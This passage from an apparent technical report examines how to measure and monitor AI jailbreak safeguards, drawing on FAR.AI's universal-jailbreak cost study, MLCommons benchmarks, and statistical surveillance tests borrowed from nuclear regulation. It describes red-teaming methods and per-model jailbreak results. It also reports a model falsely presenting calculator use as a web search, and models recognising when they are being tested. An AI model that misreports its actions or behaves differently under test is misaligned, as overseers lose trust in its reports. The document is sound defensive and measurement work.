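If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 299 attempts it reaches 95%. Even a 0.1% success rate gives nearly a 10% chance over 100 attempts. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks therefore provides weak assurance against a patient attacker who can keep trying.

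The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If an attacker keeps sending one prompt that either always works or never does, the chance of success stays at 1% however often they send it. If they try 100 different attacks and one of them always works, the chance of success is 100%. Real attackers fall somewhere between these two cases, and they can change their wording after each failure.

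Usage monitoring can reduce n. If the developer closes an account after ten attempts, the 63% falls to just under 10%, at least until the attacker opens another account. So an attack success rate is much more useful when reported with the number of attempts, such as "no more than 5% of harmful requests succeed within 50 tries".

### The gap between ordinary and attacked performance

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports how far a model's safety falls under attack. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) calls this drop the Resilience Gap and defines it as the share of safe answers to ordinary hazardous prompts minus the share of safe answers to the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. The researchers applied each attack method to all 1,200 prompts, which covered 12 kinds of hazard, and used the same automated grader for both sets of answers.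 Because the underlying requests and the grader stay the same, the difference should mostly reflect the attacks.

Attacks reduced the share of safe answers from 79.89% to 60.07% across 39 anonymous open-weight models. Every model's safety score fell, and 35 models also received a lower safety grade.

Goel and colleagues suggest that an organisation set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard, and thresholds that automatically trigger a reassessment or a return to an earlier version, before it releases a model. This is quite close to an operability limit with a specified action. They let the organisation choose the numbers.

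Any limit on the gap between ordinary and attacked scores would need a minimum attacked score beside it, because models that are often unsafe even without an attack can have a small gap. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, 6.41 points, but its ordinary score was only 59.28% and its attacked score, 52.87%, was the lowest of the 12. Hate had the largest gap, 25.71 points, but its attacked score was above average. The gap can also stay the same as a model gets worse. If a model's ordinary score falls from 95% to 85% and its attacked score from 85% to 75%, the gap remains 10 points while unsafe answers to ordinary prompts triple.

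The grades have a similar problem because they are relative. A model earns "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one, a model could lose its grade without changing. Goel and colleagues also say that the grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Testers use different, informal collections of attacks, so two success rates are hard to compare unless the testers state which kinds of attack they covered. MLCommons has also published a classification that puts each single-turn jailbreak in exactly one category, based on how it works. A developer could use it to describe what a test covered, though it isn't a benchmark.

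### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

The last candidate is the effort, in money or expert hours, that an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. It reflects a safeguard's purpose better than a percentage on a test set does, because a safeguard that can't stop every attack may still make attacks take more money or time than most people have. SecurityWeek reported that, at Fable 5's launch, an external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak.

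The hours needed to find a jailbreak depend on who is searching, and a thousand hours of searching by novices may achieve less than fifty by a specialist. Copying is a bigger problem for this measure, because once someone posts a working jailbreak, others can use it without searching, but the measured time to find one from scratch stays the same.

FAR.AI's study is a detailed attempt to estimate the cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted most of them because developers tend to patch widely circulated prompts. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others add to it, disguise it or follow it up. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone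 who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

The 360 harmful requests from the baseline test served as the attackers' goals. There are 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical requests that would be dangerous however politely phrased, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half make their harmful aim plain.

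The team tested in three stages because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24. The team tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests, and any that worked on at least three quarters of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details the graders were looking for.

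| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

This table includes any jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains, so FAR.AI's idea of "universal" is narrower than most people's.

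Results for a single domain can differ a lot from the total. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. A single figure for the whole model would not show the improvement in biology, so each domain probably needs its own safety function and limit.

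The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. The simplest estimate divides what the team spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A second assumes an attacker who wants only one, screens each combination on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly the price per attempt, times the number of combinations tried, times the attempts per combination, corrected so that variations on one trick do not count as separate weaknesses. A third estimate skips the eight-request screening.

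FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards as $24, apparently using the simple average. The second method gives $206 and the third $954. The models came out in the same order whichever settings the team used, so their ranking is fairly solid. But a regulator who set a threshold of $500 would pass or fail the same safeguard depending on the formula. The price per attempt also comes from the developer's price list, so a developer that halved its prices would roughly halve the measured cost of breaking its safeguards.

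Unlike $58, "more than $14,000" is a statistical lower bound for cases where the search found nothing. The team reports the same bound for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of a particular safeguard. Finding no universal combination among 1,000 random ones is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 0.3% of combinations being universal, or roughly 300,000 of the 100 million if the sample is representative.

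Timm and colleagues list several other limits:

- They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A score of zero could therefore persist while such attacks improved.
- They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would have helped a real attacker.
- Their costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.
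- Some of the chemistry and explosives requests could have legitimate uses.
- Their graders missed about 24% of true successes, so the real number of universal jailbreaks may be higher.

They also tested the models only in chat, not as agents that use tools. The results date from the summer of 2026, and developers have since replaced some of these models. When the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its own public tracker in December, it named Fable 5.2 among the models it had tested.

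Even so, the study is useful for setting limits because it shows that outsiders can run one test on several developers' safeguards and get results that clearly separate them. Random search and expert guidance also identified much the same weak spots in the two vulnerable models, so a cheap automated search may be enough to show where a safeguard of that kind is weak, even though it finds far fewer jailbreaks.

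### A stated set of attacks to withstand

FAR.AI also turned its test into a requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. The standard requires developers to deploy safeguards that prevent any known or easily found jailbreak built from the listed techniques from reliably obtaining practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails can be broken with methods that other developers already stop, though passing does not make a model secure.

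The Standard could supply the "stated set" of attacks in the illustrative function for Fable 5. It would then serve the same purpose as the list of accidents in a reactor's safety analysis. A developer could give a definite reason for judging that a safeguard had failed, and could not excuse the failure by saying that no model is fully robust.

A reactor's list starts from what could go wrong at the plant, but FAR.AI built its list from attacks that are easy to obtain and for which working defences exist. It left the more powerful adaptive methods for a later version. If the attackers who matter most have skill and money, a safeguard could meet the Standard and still fail against them.

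"Reliably" also needs a number before anyone can use the Standard as an operability limit. FAR.AI's tests use the 75% cut-off, which is reasonable for ranking models but probably too high as the point at which a safeguard stops counting as operable. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of biological weapons requests would not count as universal, but it would still be a very serious failure.

FAR.AI plans to revise the Standard as attacks and defences develop, so a safeguard could pass Version 1.0 in July and fail Version 2.0 the following year without having changed. A regulator would have to decide whether such a safeguard is inoperable at once or whether the developer has until a later date to upgrade it.

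### What Anthropic publishes about its classifiers

Anthropic's recent announcements contain figures on both kinds of error, but these figures can rarely be combined. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were stricter than ideal. SecurityWeek reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran without a fallback to the weaker model. This figure does not measure the false positive rate, because some fallbacks are correct, one session can contain many requests, and many sessions have nothing to do with biology or computer security. If only one session in ten touched on those subjects, a fallback in 5% of all sessions would mean a fallback in half of the relevant ones.

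In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. It said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research, but the announcement gives no recall figure. The fall could mean that the classifier has become much better at telling medical questions from weapons questions or, at least in part, that Anthropic has loosened the cut-off. Anthropic later described the 85% as a fall in blocks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim.

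The September figures for Fable 5.1 are even harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the drop comes from the decision to allow vulnerability finding, so it reflects a change in the safety function as well as any gain in accuracy. After commissioning tests from two outside organisations and automated testing by Gray Swan, Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It had said earlier that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The two statements use different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether protection improved or worsened between versions.

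To answer that, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same sets of harmful and harmless requests and publish all four rates. It would also have to score both classifiers against the same version of the scope, or the vulnerability requests it now allows would count as misses.

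## Testing for a fall in performance

Running an old and a new classifier on the same requests shows which is better. To run a surveillance test on either one, the developer has to repeat the measurement on a schedule under the same conditions. The test counts misses in a sample, and chance alone can push that count across a limit in either direction. For example, a classifier that misses 12 of 200 harmful requests has caught 94% of the sample, but its true detection rate could be above or below a 95% limit.

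### How the test would run

The developer needs one set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, and should keep both from the staff who train and tune the safeguard. MLCommons likewise divides its main safety benchmark into a practice set for development and a held-out official set. Goel and colleagues built a jailbreak benchmark on top of it using prompts from the practice set, so some developers may already have tuned their models on the underlying requests.

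A developer can measure recall without a grader, because the system's logs record whether the classifier blocked each request. Measuring the attack success rate requires a grader, which should stay the same from test to test. Goel and colleagues used one automated grader throughout. They also ask organisations to record the benchmark version, the random seeds and the grader's settings, and to keep a log of all prompts and answers with hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal later changes). If the developer has to replace the grader, it can run the old and new graders on the same stored answers and measure how much their results differ.

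The test should also go through the same system that customers use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much this matters at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used graders to count the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic.

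One of the 20 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and production. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer who tests a classifier on a separate research server could make similarly large errors from the same kind of mismatch.

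A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own past conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional test runs as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. The tests mostly covered coding, question-answering and misalignment, so the figures may not carry over to jailbreak tests. Even so, a surveillance test could send its requests one at a time, mixed in with ordinary traffic, to look like normal use. The staff who monitor usage would then need a way to recognise the test accounts so that they don't spend time investigating colleagues.

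A sensible schedule might be a full test every week and another after any change to the model, the classifier, its cut-off or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Testing only at launch would probably miss many changes in performance. In OpenAI's data, the median variation in misbehaviour rates within one deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt and other adjustments explain some of the variation within deployments. Goel and colleagues would also repeat the test when a new class of attack appears.

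Finally, the developer has to fix the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and was counted as successful if any of them worked, while the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak. When they sent each request 50 times at a high randomness setting, they got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. A surveillance test that went from one attempt per request to ten would show a sharp fall in safety even if the safeguard had not changed.

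### How many test items a limit needs

Suppose a classifier catches every item in a test. If its true recall is r and the items are independent, the chance of that result is

rⁿ

for n items. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the test must be long enough that a classifier with recall of exactly 95% would get through it without a miss no more than 5% of the time. Setting 0.95ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or 58.4, so the test needs 59 items. A handy approximation is to divide three by the permitted miss rate.

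| Recall to be shown, with 95% confidence | Items needed with no misses | Items needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier will often fail such a short test. A classifier that misses 2.5% of requests, half of what a 95% limit allows, has only a 22% chance of catching all 59 items. The chance of passing is about the same in the other two rows, and it rises to just under a third in the longer tests that allow one miss.

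A longer test that allows more misses is fairer. Timm and colleagues use a standard formula to work out how many requests an attacker would need to confirm that a jailbreak is universal. By the same formula, a classifier with true recall of 97% needs about 630 test items for an 80% chance of proving that its recall exceeds 95%, and about 1,020 for a 95% chance.

Sending a thousand requests is easy, but writing a thousand distinct and realistic requests for help with weapons is hard, and somebody has to check them. FAR.AI's set has 72 requests per domain. Even if a safeguard misses none of them, 72 independent requests can only show that its recall is at least about 96%.

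Testing for a very low failure rate takes an unmanageable number of samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about ten million samples to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. Simple counting is practical for checking a limit of 95% or 99% on a stated test set, but impractical for a limit of 99.999%.

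### When the result is ambiguous

Suppose the lower limit for recall is 95% and a classifier misses 12 of 200 test items. Measured recall is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 97%. The interval includes the limit, so the test doesn't show whether true recall is above or below it. A classifier with recall of exactly 95% would miss 12 or more of the 200 items about 30% of the time.

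The decision then depends on which side has to prove its case. If the safeguard counts as operable until the test shows otherwise, the developer declares it inoperable only when the number of misses would be surprising for a classifier at the limit. If the developer has to prove operability, the number of misses has to be surprisingly low. With a 5% chance of error in each case, 200 items give these results:

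| Misses in 200 | Measured recall | Presumed operable | Proof of operability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 98% or more | Operable | Operable |
| 5 to 15 | 92.5% to 97.5% | Operable | Inoperable |
| 16 or more | 92% or less | Inoperable | Inoperable |

Any result from 5 to 15 misses is decided by the presumption alone, and most realistic results fall in that range.

The case for presuming operability is that false alarms do harm. A classifier with true recall of 97% would fail the stricter rule in 72% of 200-item tests. The developer would repeatedly restrict access or tighten a filter that was working, legitimate users would lose service, and staff would soon start ignoring the alarm. Nuclear plant operators already presume that equipment stays operable between tests, because they could hardly run a plant if they had to disprove every doubt about a pump first.

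A presumption of operability, however, lets bad classifiers through. A classifier whose true recall has fallen to 94% would be declared inoperable in only about 15% of tests, and one at 92% in only slightly more than half. The developer also designs the test, and this presumption rewards a weak one. With 20 items, the classifier would have to miss four, a measured recall of 80%, before anyone could declare it inoperable. If the developer must instead prove operability, a 20-item test is useless to it, because it needs at least 59 items even with a perfect score. The burden of proof therefore also determines who has a reason to pay for a larger test.

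The nuclear presumption applies only to equipment that staff have already declared operable, so it doesn't cover a generator that has just come out of maintenance. An AI rule could likewise require developers to prove that a safeguard is operable at launch and after each change, and presume that it stays operable between changes. The rule would also set a minimum test size, so that a test too small to detect a fall in performance couldn't keep the presumption in place. This arrangement seems the most reasonable, though developers change their models and classifiers so often that they might spend much of the year having to prove operability.

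More testing can settle some ambiguous results, but those close to the limit may stay unresolved. If the developer extended the test to 1,000 items and recall stayed at 94%, the interval would still include 95%. The developer would need about 3,100 items for an 80% chance of showing that a classifier with 94% recall is below a 95% limit. The rule therefore needs a deadline after which the developer must treat an unresolved result as either a failure or a pass.

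### False alarms from repeated tests

If a developer runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The average is 2.6 false alarms a year.

This assumes that each week's items are a fresh random draw from a large bank. If the developer instead sends the same 200 requests every week to a classifier that always gives the same score to the same text, the result can't change by chance, but repeating the test adds no information about other requests.

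A fixed set is useful after an update because the developer can compare the two versions request by request. Suppose the old classifier misses 30 of 1,000 requests and the new one misses 45. The new one misses 25 requests that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this bad would happen only about 1% of the time. Comparing the two totals as if they came from separate samples gives weaker evidence of a decline, because the corresponding probability is about 4%.

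A developer that tests a fresh sample each week could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. A 0.1% false alarm rate per test keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but the test then misses most moderate declines. Adding up the evidence over several weeks works better. Statisticians developed sequential tests and cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts to do this in the mid-20th century, mainly for factory inspection.

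A CUSUM chart keeps a running score. Each week, the developer adds the number of misses and subtracts an allowance, and resets the score to zero if it goes negative. In symbols:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is this week's misses and k is the allowance. The alarm sounds when S reaches a set value, h.

Suppose a classifier launched with 97% recall, so that it should miss about 6 of 200 requests a week, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 94%, or about 12 misses. A natural allowance is halfway between them, at 9. With the alarm set at 8, six weeks might look like this:

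| Week | Misses | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 (alarm) |

The run of weeks is alarming here, even though no single week is. With these settings, a healthy classifier would trigger a false alarm less than once in 40 years on average. If recall fell to 94%, the chart would detect the fall in a little over three weeks. Testing each week separately would require a threshold of 16 misses in a week to keep the false alarm rate similarly low, and detection would take nearly seven weeks.

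The chart detects a decline from the launch figure, even one that stays within the limit. A fall from 97% to 96% would eventually set off an alarm, although 96% meets a 95% limit. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation and a larger test, and the operability decision should depend on whether performance meets the limit.

The sequential probability ratio test suits a single decision, such as whether to put a new classifier into service. It updates a score after every item and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the developer is testing whether recall is 97% or 94%, with a 5% error rate each way, each miss adds 0.69 to the score and each catch subtracts 0.031. The developer accepts the classifier if the score reaches −2.94 and rejects it at +2.94. A classifier that catches the first 94 requests passes, and one that misses five of the first 20 fails. The developer can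 keep adding items until the test reaches a decision without biasing the result, whereas extending an ordinary test until it looks good amounts to repeating a failed test.

### Prompts that fail together

All these calculations assume that test items are independent. Test writers often produce hundreds of prompts by filling in a few templates, so a classifier that misses one prompt will probably miss others from the same template.

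Kim and colleagues found that language models' errors on school mathematics problems were heavily clustered. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers, and gave them to three small models. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's errors came when a particular fraction was 2/7. For the other two models, they found problems where a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the errors. The degree of clustering may differ for safeguards, since the study tested mathematics problems rather than jailbreaks. Still, a classifier that can't read one kind of encoding could well miss nearly every prompt that uses it.

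The usual correction divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent prompts to 1 for prompts that always succeed or fail together. Suppose the 200 items in the earlier example came from 20 templates of ten prompts each, with ρ = 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so they are worth about 36 independent items. The interval for recall widens from 90–97% to roughly 81–98%.

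The effect on a test with no misses can be worse. If 300 prompts come from ten templates, and the safeguard always catches either all of a template's prompts or none of them, the developer has only ten independent observations. Ten catches show only that recall is at least 74%, whereas 300 independent catches would have shown that it is at least 99%.

Timm and colleagues make a similar correction when they count jailbreaks. They measure how much the techniques in each pair of jailbreaks overlap and reduce the count when the overlap is high. Ten equally effective jailbreaks count as 1.8 distinct ones if every pair has an overlap of 0.5.

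The results of a surveillance test should include the number of templates and attack methods covered, as well as the number of prompts. Adding a new template is usually better than adding ten more prompts to an old one.

### Errors in the grading

When a test measures the attack success rate, some of the recorded successes are mistakes by the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. If the true rate is α, the grader recognises a share T of the real successes, and it wrongly flags a share F of the failures, then the measured rate will on average be

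Tα + F(1 − α)

In their example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of error on each system, the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Equal grader accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. Compared with their labels, the automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. With these error rates, if the true attack success rate against a well-defended model is 1%, the measured rate would be about 3%, and three quarters of the recorded successes would be false. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate would be about 24.5%. The grader's errors therefore make the difference between strong and weak safeguards look smaller than it is.

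A developer can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate, but the estimate is only as precise as the grader's known error rates. With FAR.AI's figures, a measured rate of 5% gives a true rate of 3.6%. But the confidence interval for the grader's false positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5.2% down to 0.8%. If the limit were 2%, the developer could not tell whether the true rate exceeded it.

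The problem is hardest for the safeguards that work best. Timm and colleagues included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in their check and found no real jailbreaks among them, so they could not measure how often the grader misses a jailbreak of those models.

Human labels are also uncertain. The labellers first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks. The grader had marked none of the five as jailbreaks, and a blind second review reclassified them all as failed jailbreaks. The reviewers rechecked only the cases where the labellers and the grader disagreed, so the second review could only raise the grader's measured agreement with the human labels.

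A constant grading error is less harmful in a surveillance test because it affects every week in the same way. But when the model changes, the grader's errors can change too. Suppose the true attack success rate stays at 10%, but a new model's writing style reduces the share of real jailbreaks the grader recognizes from 76% to 67%. The measured rate falls from 9.7% to 8.8%, and the developer wrongly reports an improvement. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured success rates fell as answers grew longer, possibly for this reason. The developer should therefore have people label a new sample after each model change and calculate error rates separately for each domain. FAR.AI's grader, for example, missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber.

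Tests of recall avoid this problem but depend on the requests being labelled correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" political requests from a published test set and judged that only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to break. If 3% of the requests labelled harmful are harmless, a perfect classifier would score 97%, and a developer could raise that score by making the classifier block requests it should allow.

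### Test sets that go stale

A protected test set loses its protection over time, because developers investigate misses and write new training examples based on them, which gradually trains the classifier on the test. Suppose a set has 1,000 requests and the developer has in effect trained on 600 of them. If the classifier now catches all 600 but only 90% of the other 400, measured recall is 96%, while recall on new requests is 90%.

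The developer can check for this by mixing in new requests of the same kind. If the classifier catches 98% of 500 old requests and 92% of 200 new ones, the six-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. But the new requests may be harder, so the same people should write both sets to the same specification. The developer could also hold back part of the original batch for later use.

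Attackers also switch to new methods. If a classifier catches 97% of attacks that use known methods and 60% of those that use a new one, overall recall is about 93% when a tenth of attacks use the new method and about 79% when half do. Recall measured on a test set with only the old methods would stay at 97%. Published jailbreaks lose their value as test items especially quickly, because developers tend to patch them.

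Williams and colleagues roughly measured how much an old set reduces accuracy. They repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of recent traffic. The average error in the predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is a fairly modest loss for data two years old or more, but the loss may be greater with attackers, who, unlike ordinary users, have a reason to avoid the requests in the set.

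One practical way to do this is to divide the test into two parts. A fixed part shows whether the system has changed, and a rotating part, with new requests and recent attack methods, shows whether it still works against current attacks. The developer should report the two scores separately, because a single average would hide a fall in the rotating score and couldn't be compared with last month's average after the rotating part changed.

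### Failures too rare for the test set

A model that handles billions of requests can fail many times in ways that a test of a few thousand items will probably miss. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limitation, even though it is much larger in scale. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

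Several groups have tried to estimate such rates without sampling at that scale. A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer if it is sent again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each request in a small test and look at how the highest values grow as the test gets larger. If p is the highest chance among n requests, −log(−log p) tends to rise linearly with log n, and they extend the line to the size of the real deployment.

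Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line predicts about 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

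A factor of ten is too coarse to tell whether recall is 94% or 95%. But a developer could use the method to detect trouble before the first recorded miss, because the chance of a harmful answer can rise from 0.1% to 1% while the model still refuses every request in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest value for live monitoring.

Other methods oversample failures and correct for it. Kim and colleagues' program learned which versions of a problem tended to cause errors, tested those more often, and gave their results proportionally less weight. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs by a factor of 156. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version for harmful answers, which samples from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and reweights the results. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500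 samples. However, it requires access to the model's internal activations, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare behaviors using only the model's answers. They break a rare event into steps and multiply the probabilities of each step given the one before. If one prompt in ten gives a fairly bad answer, one in ten of those gives a worse one, and a fifth of those are severe, the severe rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They haven't applied the method to jailbreaks, and they warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial set of prompts and don't predict rates in real use.

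That warning applies in some form to all these methods, because each estimates a rate for a particular population of requests. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. A forecast of one failure in a million requests could therefore be accurate when it is made but badly wrong after somebody posts a new jailbreak.

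## Deriving the limit from risk

A surveillance test measures a safeguard's miss rate, but someone still has to decide what rate is too high. A developer can set this limit by comparing the safeguard with its past performance or with other developers' safeguards, or by working back from the amount of harm people would tolerate.

### A baseline, a peer floor or a tolerable harm

Under a baseline limit, a safeguard counts as degraded when it performs clearly worse than it did at launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a baseline in words by committing Anthropic to classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Those initial classifiers were the language models that Anthropic first used to screen requests and answers for weapons content.

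The best argument for a baseline is that a developer can apply it today, because it requires only a test and a launch figure, not a theory of harm. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes a comparison of this kind. On one set of jailbreak attempts, an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack caught 93.1%, and the new one caught 98.3%, so misses fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. The attacks came from tests of an early version, however, and may favour the newer classifiers.

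A baseline doesn't show whether launch performance was good enough, and measuring against it favors developers who start with weak safeguards. A developer who launches with 60% recall can stay at 60% forever, while one who slips from 99% to 97% has to declare a problem. The baseline can also drift if the developer resets it with every release. If each version may miss a quarter more than the last, the miss rate can triple in five versions. Anthropic's wording avoids this drift by referring to the initial classifiers, but each miss may do more harm as models become more capable.

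A peer floor, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, requires a developer to match the level of protection that others already achieve. A company cannot easily call that level impossible when a competitor provides it. A floor also makes sense because an attacker who can choose between similar models will probably pick the one with the weakest safeguards.

Peers can all have weak safeguards, and those safeguards can all get weaker. Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer pauses to improve its protections and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase. A floor based on companies with such clauses could fall. A regulator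 could prevent this by letting the floor move only upwards, but the floor would still reflect what is achievable rather than what is safe.

A risk-based limit starts from a tolerable amount of harm and works back to the miss rate that would produce it. Only this approach gives a reason for the number chosen. The limit also tightens as the model becomes more dangerous, and a developer can make up for a weaker classifier with better monitoring. But setting the limit requires figures that nobody has. Anthropic considered a quantitative target in 2025 and decided against it because it could not base its risk estimates on "solid real-world statistics". It chose a qualitative standard instead, to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to harm.

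That objection is strong, but a qualitative standard also depends on unstated assumptions about how likely and how bad the harm is.

### How the NRC grades a deficiency

The NRC has used risk to grade plants' mistakes since 2000. Suppose a plant writes an inadequate maintenance procedure, and a pump fails because of it. NRC staff estimate how much the deficiency added to the yearly probability of core damage, in which the reactor fuel overheats and breaks down. They then give the finding a colour. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets these cut-offs:

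| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A second set of cut-offs, ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactive material. The numbers have been stable. The NRC (2011) used the same Red and Yellow cut-offs, though it then called Yellow "substantial".

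The result depends on how long the problem lasted, which the NRC calls the exposure time. Suppose the failed pump adds core damage risk at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year while it is out of service. If the plant finds and repairs it after a week, the added risk is about 2 in 1,000,000, and the finding is White. If that takes 73 days, a fifth of a year, the added risk is 2 in 100,000, and the finding is Yellow. The NRC explained in 2000 that the process covers the whole period of degradation and was not designed to judge how close a single event came to damaging the core.

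The colours grade the plant's performance, so a pump failure gets a colour only if it resulted from poor performance. By the same logic, a jailbreak that no competent developer could have foreseen would go ungraded, even if it did great harm. A plant with a Green finding must still meet its technical specifications. The process is also slow, with a goal of 255 days for a final decision. It suits a regulator who wants to know afterwards how serious a lapse was, but a developer needs a limit set before its classifier fails.

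An AI version would need a substitute for core damage frequency. Core damage is a useful measure because it comes partway between a broken pump and harm to the public. Many different equipment failures can lead to it, and analysts have long records of those failures. The closest AI equivalent may be an event such as "a person without vetted access gets sustained help with all the main steps towards a mass-casualty weapon". An analyst could estimate its frequency without predicting how many people would die, but would still have to guess how many people would try to get such help.

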